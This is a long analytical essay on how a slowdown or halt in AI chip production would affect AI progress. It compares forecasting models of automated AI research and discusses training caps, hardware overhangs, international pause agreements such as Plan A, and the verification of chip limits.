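Partial automation could also produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that step's cost to zero, the total cost of training would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI systems are better at problems with quick, cheap tests, such as making existing code run faster, than at designing new kinds of models.

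### How much research AI systems do now

The companies' own figures show very rapid automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

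The share of code is a poor measure of research, since writing code is only part of the work and more code doesn't necessarily mean better models. The 26% figure is more useful because it covers 378 categories of work, weighted by staff time. But Anthropic has not published the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them. Even if the figure is accurate, the effect on research could be modest. In Tadepalli's model, with his central value of 0.61 for how easily one task can replace another, automating 26% of tasks could speed up research by at most about 2.2 times. Automating 90% could speed it up by as much as 370 times. (AI also helps people with the tasks they still do, which this calculation ignores.)

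OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Such heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but these figures don't show how many improvements the agents found.

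An outside test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had less impressive results. It was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, with each 1% gain taking them roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. AI agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder. Starting this late made the task hard, but a company whose hardware had stopped growing would also be starting from optimized software.

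### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI systems would have to help with research for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which rises about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so the next doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. Each point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%, which compounds to nearly a doubling over 4.5 points.

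The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but appear to be getting stronger.

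This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they become 10 times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the fourfold productivity gain would be enough. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, amounts to about 4% per point and would still fall short. Research inputs may also have more than tripled each year since companies began to use agents heavily, which would raise the threshold again. The loop is therefore probably still too weak to sustain itself, but Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the point where it could.

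## Estimates of how much AI progress would slow

An end to hardware growth would slow AI progress as long as automated research can't sustain itself. Two models give estimates of how much. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress is proportional to the growth of compute. In the AI Futures Model, AI systems gradually take over research, so new chips matter less over time. In that model, if compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, the full automation of coding would be delayed by about nine years. If it stopped at the start of 2029, the delay would be only one year.

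### Progress in proportion to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR calculates it from 228 software tasks, each rated by how long a professional needs to complete it (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). GPT-4's time horizon is 4 minutes. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

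The model has two equations. In the first,

*Y* = *F*(*AC*),

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, so *AC* is effective compute. *F* can be any smooth function. The second equation has the same form as the formula for the feedback loop in automated research:

growth rate of *A* = *cE*^λ / *A*^β.

Here *E* is the compute used for experiments, not researchers' effort. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a lack of researchers, human or artificial, never holds back progress. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

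Suppose experiment compute, *E*, grows at a steady rate. The growth rate of *A*, the level of algorithms, falls when *A*^β grows faster than *E*^λ and rises when *A*^β grows more slowly. It settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, where *A*^β and *E*^λ grow equally fast.

Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rate of *C* and *A*. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, this becomes

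growth rate of *Y* = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute.

Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. (These are logarithmic rates, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth.)

Adding human researchers to the second equation changes the result only slightly. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, if compute stopped growing entirely, the growth of time horizons would eventually slow by about 90%.

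### A check on two families of models

If γ is constant, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the horizons of the Qwen models from other benchmarks.

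They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but used the same slope for all of them. This slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for their size. Adjusting the compute figures for this raised the R² to 0.949. The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

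The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from 30 data points and only two families. It also tests only the first equation, not the more doubtful assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone.

Some flattening remained even after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line, the R² rose to 0.972 and the predicted slowdown became much worse, because on the curve each further gain in time horizon takes more compute than the last.

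### Forecasts under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a slowdown using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that hardware would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate and that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

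This is milder than a production plateau, because the compute OpenAI adds each year keeps rising. It most resembles the case in which chips stop improving, although here the cause is slower growth in spending. Even so, some delays are long. AI systems would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the years of slow growth. AI systems would reach a one-week horizon at 50% reliability only two years late, since they would make most of the progress toward it before 2028. With the curved fit, this delay grows to seven years.

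Two things have changed since November 2025. Time horizons have grown faster, doubling about every four months since developers began to scale up reinforcement learning, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). OpenAI also expects its data centers to draw at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Both changes should shorten the delays. Over three years, time horizons grow about 35-fold if they double every seven months and about 500-fold if they double every four, so AI systems would pass many more milestones before compute growth slowed. But the faster pace may not last. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model, suspects it came from the temporary surge in compute for reinforcement learning. The dates in the 2025 forecast are probably too late now, but harder milestones would still be delayed more, for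 the same reason as before.

### What the equations imply if compute stops growing

If compute stopped growing, AI progress would continue for a long time at a falling rate. The proportional rule is of little use in this case because it describes growth after the rates have settled, so it implies no progress when compute is constant.

The second equation shows how fast. Set experiment compute constant, let *g* be the initial growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and measure efficiency relative to its starting level. The equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = *gA*^(1−β), and its solution is

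*A*(*t*) = (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β).

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms currently improve 3.5-fold a year, so *g* = ln 3.5, or about 1.25. If β = 1, algorithms would be about 7 times as efficient after five years (1 + 1.25 × 5), compared with 525 times at the current pace.

| How fast ideas get harder to find | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
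| β = 0.3 | 2.9× | 12× | 34× | 181× |
| β = 0.5 | 2.6× | 8.3× | 17× | 53× |
| β = 1 | 2.3× | 4.8× | 7.3× | 14× |
| Old pace continues | 3.5× | 43× | 525× | 276,000× |

These figures are calculated from the second equation and are not forecasts that Whitfill and colleagues published. They leave out labor, so they don't account for growing research staffs or automated researchers.

The starting rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. With β = 1, that range gives a total gain of 4 to 19 times after five years. Algorithms that depend on scale could make the initial drop sharper, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress for this reason. If progress fell at once to 1.9-fold a year, the rate Forethought calculated for training runs of constant size, and then kept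 slowing with β = 1, algorithms would improve about 4-fold in five years.

The same equations give a rough result for each of the four ways hardware growth can stop. The table below starts from the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 and assumes a developer keeps the same share of it. It sets λ and β to 1, which makes their ratio close to the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use, and sets γ to 0.454. The first row extends recent growth rates.

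| Case | Compute after 5 years | Algorithmic efficiency | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 391× | 525× | 260× |
| Chips stop improving | 17× | 41× | 20× |
| Production plateau | 4× | 17× | 7× |
| Stock plateau | 1× | 7× | 2.5× |
| Supply cut-off, 9% lost each year | 0.6× | 6× | 1.8× |

At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a sevenfold gain took about a year and a half and a 2.5-fold gain took about nine months. A production plateau would therefore stretch a year and a half of normal progress over five years, and a stock plateau would stretch nine months of progress over the same period. Most of the slowdown would come from growth stopping, and a supply cut-off would be only slightly worse than a stock plateau over these five years because most chips would still be running.

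### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, built its model to predict when AI systems will take over AI research. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model estimates how much effective compute is needed to reach that milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

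It then simulates a leading company's research year by year:

1. Effective compute determines which coding tasks AI systems can do. The more tasks they can do, the more coding labor the company has.
2. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many useful experiments the company can run.
3. The number of experiments, multiplied by "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), gives research effort.
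4. Research effort improves algorithms by an equation of the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' second one, with research effort in place of experiment compute.
5. Better algorithms raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

One of the developers used the model, with Kokotajlo's choice of parameters, to test what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing. By default, the Automated Coder arrives in early 2030, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, follows 1.33 years later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 and superintelligence well over five years after that. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031 and superintelligence about four years later.

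Both runs describe a stock plateau, but for a single company.

The developer also worked through the 2027 result by hand. In the model, a tenfold increase in experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundredfold increase in human labor raises it two- or threefold. Experiment compute has been growing about 3-fold a year and human labor about 2-fold, and in the model both slow down by 2030. At these rates, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually slow toward 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the first 12 years. Training compute would also stop contributing to growth in effective compute, which would roughly halve progress again. At a quarter of the normal speed, three years of progress would take twelve, as in the full simulation.

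The hand calculation leaves out automation, which would speed up research, and a limit on how much automation can help. In the full model, coding labor can't fully replace experiments, so even unlimited coding labor would raise research effort at most 15-fold if experiment compute stayed constant. The figure of 15 is little more than a guess, since the developers' 90% range for this cap is about 2 to 200. The cap doesn't apply to research taste, because better judgment gets more out of each experiment.

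### Why two years make such a difference

When a company's compute stops growing, it keeps the chips it has and loses only those it would have added later. A company that stops at the start of 2029 has already had two more years of rapid growth. At 3-fold a year, it would have nine times as much compute as at the start of 2027. It also has better algorithms and more automated coders.

By then the company is also close to its goal. The Automated Coder is 3.2 years away at the start of 2027 and 1.2 years away at the start of 2029. Each further step on constant compute takes longer than the last, so the company can finish the last 1.2 years of work while its research is still moving at nearly full speed, but finishing 3.2 years of work would take it through years of increasingly slow progress.

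The result therefore depends heavily on the forecast for the default date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, a stop at the start of 2027 would come a year and a half before the milestone, so the delay would probably be much closer to one year than to nine.

### Where the models disagree

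Whitfill and colleagues' second equation gives much longer delays than the AI Futures Model for the same two stops. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows almost 12-fold a year. A milestone 3.2 years away requires about 2,500 times as much effective compute as the company has, and one 1.2 years away requires 19 times as much. The table shows how long better algorithms alone would take to make up the difference.

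| Time to the milestone if compute keeps growing | AI Futures Model | Whitfill equation, β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 years | 12 years | 25 years | 78 years | 2,000 years |
| 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 14 years |

The figure of 2,000 years shows how much the estimates depend on labor, though it isn't a serious forecast. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a company with constant compute has no other way to speed up its research, whereas in the AI Futures Model the company's human staff keeps growing and AI systems take over more of the coding and develop better research taste.

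The models also differ in how time horizons respond to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that each doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute as the one before, or a larger increase if the curved fit is used. In the AI Futures Model, each doubling usually takes a smaller increase than the last. Its developers reason that some future AI system will outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and that the horizon could never become infinite if every doubling took the same increase.

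Thomas Kwa of METR points out that changing the second assumption, how quickly doublings get easier, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a bigger shift than the nine-year delay from stopping compute growth in 2027. Kokotajlo found that, with his other parameters, making each doubling as hard as the last would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, though using the recent doubling time of about four months would bring it back to 2030. He also lists problems with the data. For example, the people who set the human times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and a model that gets better at some tasks can occasionally receive a shorter time horizon.

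METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model by Kwa that does not use time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Growth in human staff slows even more sharply, from doubling every year to 10% a year. In the median run, AI systems still automate over 99% of AI research and development by 2032.

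This suggests that a gradual slowdown after 2029 might come too late to matter much. But Kwa wrote the model up in about 15 hours, and most of its parameters are educated guesses. He also says progress could stall if growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and companies find no new methods worth spending on. Barring that or a deliberate slowdown, he expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036.

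In his model, as in the AI Futures Model, research currently depends mostly on compute. With the middle values of his parameter ranges and before any automation, growth in compute accounts for about 80% of the growth in research input, compared with 70% in the AI Futures Model. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether automated labor can become the main source of that growth before hardware growth ends. Whitfill and Wu found evidence both for and against the idea that labor can easily substitute for compute, so their estimates don't settle the dispute.

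Whitfill and colleagues' model seems too pessimistic about a late stop in compute growth, because AI systems already do a growing share of research work and the model does not count it. If growth stops years before AI systems can do most research, both models predict a severe slowdown. A fourfold slowdown is a reasonable middle estimate in that case, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

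### What would continue on the same hardware

Even a severe slowdown would not mean that progress stopped. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a halt if growth in the leading developers' compute slows around 2029. Companies could still buy more chips with flat spending, and they could research and train new models with the compute they already had.

AI companies could train new models even if their stock of chips stopped growing, because training doesn't use up the chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used a tenth of them for training at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, a three-month run would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 40 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI could do four such runs a year without buying more chips, and each could benefit from better data and methods than the one before.

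DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how better methods can help make up for a limited supply of compute. US export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, and the final training run took about 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with about 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI attributes this efficiency to several changes to the model's design and the use of less precise numbers in training. But it adds that the most important of these methods work best at large scale, so a company with constant compute might find fewer of them over time.

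A leading developer could also keep growing for a while by taking over compute that other companies use. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world's stock stopped growing then and they rented all of it, their compute would grow five- to sevenfold. That is little more than a year of growth at their recent rate of about fourfold a year, and they would have to outbid every other user to get it.

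Running finished models would also keep getting cheaper. The algorithms for running them have recently improved about threefold a year. At half that pace on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7-fold a year, the same chips could handle about 15 times as many requests after five years. Developers could use the added capacity to serve more people, let models reason for longer, or free chips for research. Businesses could also keep finding uses for existing models, and the revenue would help developers pay for experiments even if the models improved slowly.

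## Deliberate limits on compute, and what happens when they end

Governments could also limit compute on purpose, either by stopping factories from making AI chips or by letting production continue and forbidding developers to train models above a certain size. Both policies would slow AI while they lasted. Developers would have about as many chips at the end of a production halt as when it began, but they could have many times more by the end of a training cap, so AI progress might suddenly jump when the cap was lifted.

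### How a training cap builds up an overhang

Researchers call this unused compute a hardware overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable, mainly by training with more compute, if they wanted to and the rules permitted it. Its size is the number of orders of magnitude by which training runs could grow. If a developer could soon do a run 100 times as large as the cap permits, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

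If the world's stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a cap would add about one order of magnitude of overhang in two years and 2.6 in five. If production plateaued as calculated earlier, the cap would add only about 0.4 orders of magnitude in two years and 0.6 in five. If production stopped completely, the cap would add no further overhang, but some would still exist because developers could move chips from serving users to training.

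A training cap might also discourage investors from paying for new chips, which would keep the overhang smaller. But companies also need chips to run finished models, and demand for those chips is growing faster than supply, so companies would probably keep buying them.

### Whether progress would catch up

AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer that resumes larger training runs soon reaches the point it would have reached without the pause. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause delays every later system by three years. An overhang causes a jump only if the first model is at least partly right. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the two.

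Suppose a developer had trained a model in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 used five years later. If the model had been nearly as good as GPT-4, developers learned little from the smaller runs in between, and a developer could skip such steps after a pause too. If it had been much worse, catching up after a pause would take years. It would also help to know whether a developer can go straight to a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 500 times GPT-4's compute, without wasting most of it. Another technology's history could provide evidence if some outside event had frozen a steadily growing input, but AI Impacts doubts that a good example exists.

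The evidence is mixed. Dwarkesh Patel and Han's small training runs suggest that old recipes alone might not have held back a large early run much. But newer recipes also prevent failures in large runs, which supports AI Impacts' view that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better after a year of experience with 10²⁷. A pause would also weaken some of the feedback that speeds up AI progress, since better models bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research. A complete catch-up is therefore unlikely, but a partial one could still be fast.

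A large stock of chips could also run many copies of a model after training. A commenter on the essay estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and can run it on about 8. By that estimate, the training cluster could run more than 1,000 copies, and a stock that had kept growing during a cap could run many more.

None of this matters as long as the cap holds and nobody can evade it. The danger comes if the cap ends suddenly, for example because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it. AI Impacts suggests raising the cap gradually, or replacing it with safety audits of training runs.

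### Who proposes limits, and on what

The most detailed current proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), one of its contributors explains that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can inspect. At first they also pause all new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

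From the early 2030s, companies train stronger systems again, under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause for about five years at the level of top human experts, while researchers work on safety.

Plan A lets chip production continue, but countries hold the growth of compute to one doubling a year by trading permits, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the plan. The planners want most progress to come from larger training runs and try to slow algorithmic progress, because governments can count chips more easily than they can contain ideas. Raising the limit each year would keep the overhang small until the mid-2030s, but an overhang could build up during the five-year pause.

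The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team wants a longer delay. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. Article VI of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "AI Chip Production Monitoring", would monitor chip factories rather than close them.

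*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft, would likewise ban AI systems above a threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

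Proposals to end chip production outright come mostly from online discussion. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed that governments destroy many existing GPUs, the chip factories and the most advanced EUV machines. If the agreement later collapsed, the commenter expected it to take another 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. That is a guess, but new chip factories alone take four to five years, and the proposal would also disperse the engineers who know how to make the machines. Another commenter preferred severe limits on chip supply while letting algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

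### Why growing compute puts a deadline on a pause

A pause on training becomes harder to maintain if the stock of chips keeps growing, because a country that cheats can catch up faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much this matters. Two countries pause when the leader has AI that can automate machine learning engineering and its rival is six months behind. If the rival secretly continues, it gains capability each month by

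*a* · 2^(*t*/12) · *p* + *δG*.

The first term is the rival's own research, where *a* is its initial speed, *t* the number of months since the pause began, and *p* the productivity of research at the rival's level of capability. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every twelve months. The second term is what the rival learns from the leader, which closes a fraction *δ* (about 10.6%) of the remaining gap *G* each month.

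At first the rival gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, so the rival needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead. But the rival's own research gets faster as compute grows, even while both countries obey the agreement. A secret program that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.74. The later the program starts, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond.

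Gan then asks when both countries would still cooperate voluntarily. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from an advance that the other side doesn't discover in time. A country that gets caught cheating gets only the 1.0 from a race. Cheating therefore has no advantage over cooperating once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5.

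If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month, the chance of catching a cheater within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A 32% chance requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation yields 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate, they need at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months for a 32% chance of catching a cheater. The rival's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9.

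| Change to the example | Last month of voluntary cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Time to catch a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Rival has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

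The pause is due to end at month 36. After month 31.8, it would end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies, but cooperation doesn't break down at that point.

The calibration is illustrative, and none of these dates is a forecast for a real treaty. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says no evidence guides the values each country puts on survival and control. The game also uses lower risks of catastrophe than the rest of the model. With the rest of the model's risks, 2.3% for cooperation and 80% for a race, voluntary cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart isn't credible.

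The game also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the same calibration, a leader that waited until the pause ended would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The leader would get there at month 39.6. This stretch normally takes 18 months, but after the pause it takes only 3.6 because compute has grown 64-fold. The leader would get there at month 36 if it caught up completely and at month 54 if it progressed at the old rate, so the model predicts a large jump. Yet the risk of catastrophe is far lower than in a race because researchers have had three years to work on safety. This assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%.

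### What happens to the deadline if compute stops growing

Setting compute growth to zero in Gan's equations removes the deadline. The rival's research no longer speeds up over time, so a secret program needs about 15.1 months to catch up whether it starts in the first month or the thirtieth, which is more than the required 6.89 months.

A plateau in production would be enough to get the same result. If the stock had been growing fourfold a year and chips lasted six years, the stock would level off at about 4.5 times its initial size once production stopped growing. The rival's research would become about 2.1 times as fast, and its catch-up time would fall to about 10 months and stay there. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, the deadline would move to about month 42, still before Plan A's five years are up.

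A halt in chip production would not be enough to preserve every agreement. If a rival with as much compute as the leader were six months behind and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in about 5.1 months even if compute stayed constant. Cheaper monitoring would help more in that case. The earlier estimates also suggest that algorithms would keep improving on fixed hardware, so a secret program could still speed up, an effect Gan's equations leave out.

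### The benefits that a halt would sacrifice

The most obvious objection to limiting chip production is that AI could do a great deal of good. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the limits it proposes would mean giving up useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous. People who think the danger is small have little reason to accept this argument. In Gan's model, if the risk from a full-speed race were 25% instead of 75% for the leader, and unchanged for everyone else, voluntary cooperation at the original monitoring cost would end almost at once.

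Plan A's supporters have a different answer. Astral Codex Ten expects that companies could use expert-level AI throughout the pause to cure diseases and bring about double- or even triple-digit economic growth. But this would require a huge supply of chips, so the answer applies to a cap on capability, not to a halt in chip production. After a halt, people could still use existing models at falling cost, but the total amount of work AI could do would grow much more slowly.

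The lost benefits would also make governments less willing to cooperate. In Gan's example with constant compute and a fixed 12 months to catch a cheating leader, each country could lose about 10% of the value of cooperation to a halt before voluntary agreement became impossible.

### Whether inspectors could verify a limit

Chip production is easier to monitor than chip use because few companies make the chips or the machines used to produce them. Probably only two or three factories can run the process behind most AI chips, according to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*. Enforcing a cap on training, by contrast, requires inspectors to know what millions of chips are doing. But halting production wouldn't reveal where the existing chips are.

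The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips using customer records and the size of data centers, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5%. Gan's model gives a shorter time for a rival that only wants to catch up with the frozen frontier. Under the square-root rule, a rival with 1.5% of its chips would keep about 12% of its research speed, so catching up would take almost three years. Both times would be shorter if the country could secretly obtain new chips.

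Cheaper hardware would gradually make verification harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government couldn't secretly use the 5 to 10% of the world's computers that a dangerous project would need. If consumer chip production approached twice its current level, Plan A might require permits for consumer chips too, or new designs that can't train AI. Limiting production would delay these difficulties with verification.

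Destroying the chip industry could make a hidden stock of chips more valuable. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, apparently from the Plan A team, argued that 100,000 secret GPUs would give little advantage in Plan A's world of abundant compute but might be decisive if nobody else had any. The commenter who proposed destroying the industry answered that spies would probably find the secret project, and that its GPUs would wear out without replacements. This is a good reply for a long pause, but a project that already had efficient algorithms might not need many years.

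### Whether developers would build elsewhere

A strict limit in one country could drive developers abroad or leave its companies behind. AI Impacts warns that tough US rules could quickly make US developers largely irrelevant, and the rules with them. An agreement between the United States and China would leave developers few places to go, because most of the important companies and factories are in those two countries or in countries they can pressure.

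But getting such an agreement would be hard. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that a US president can't reorganize privately owned data centers unilaterally, since Congress, the courts and the states all have a say, and that formal treaties need the Senate's consent. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible but not how the two governments would decide what to allow.

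The United States could restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines without China's consent, but this might encourage China to build its own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says the "loaded assumptions" of US policy include the belief that US controls will hold back China's own chip production.

Even effective controls might gain little time. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the rival's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3. Halving the rate at which the rival learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, so a leader acting alone might gain more by protecting its algorithms than by restricting its rival's chips.

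## Why AI developers try to acquire more compute

Treaties and export controls would have to restrain AI developers that already want more compute than they can get. These companies need chips to serve paying customers and to build better models, and when one developer rents a chip, its competitors can't use it. So far the leading developers have grown without shrinking anyone else's supply, because the world's stock of chips is growing and they use only a minority of it. If the stock stopped growing, a developer could expand only by taking chips away from other users.

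### Who uses the world's AI chips

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, when about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's operating compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together | About 2.4 million | About 15% |

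If installation takes two quarters instead of one, only 12 million were in operation and the first three shares are a third higher. The last row is the least certain. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google says about half of its compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and ads. The table also leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Those chips might add 25% to each developer's total.

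### Customers, research and rivals

The most immediate reason AI developers need more chips is to serve paying customers. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis assumed that Anthropic would add $6 billion of annual revenue every month, or $60 billion over ten months. At its reported profit margins, Anthropic would need about $40 billion of compute a year to serve those customers. Renting a gigawatt of compute costs about $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need another 4 gigawatts on top of the 2 to 2.5 it already had, even if it added none for research. Its revenue then grew faster than he had assumed and was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year by May.

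A developer that runs short of chips can lose customers. Fortune (2023) reported that a chip shortage in 2023 made OpenAI's services slower and less reliable and delayed new features, while Google and smaller competitors launched rival products. In late 2025 Altman said that OpenAI still had to delay products for lack of compute, according to Globes' *איך סם אלטמן רתם את עמק הסיליקון לחלום ה-AI שלו*.

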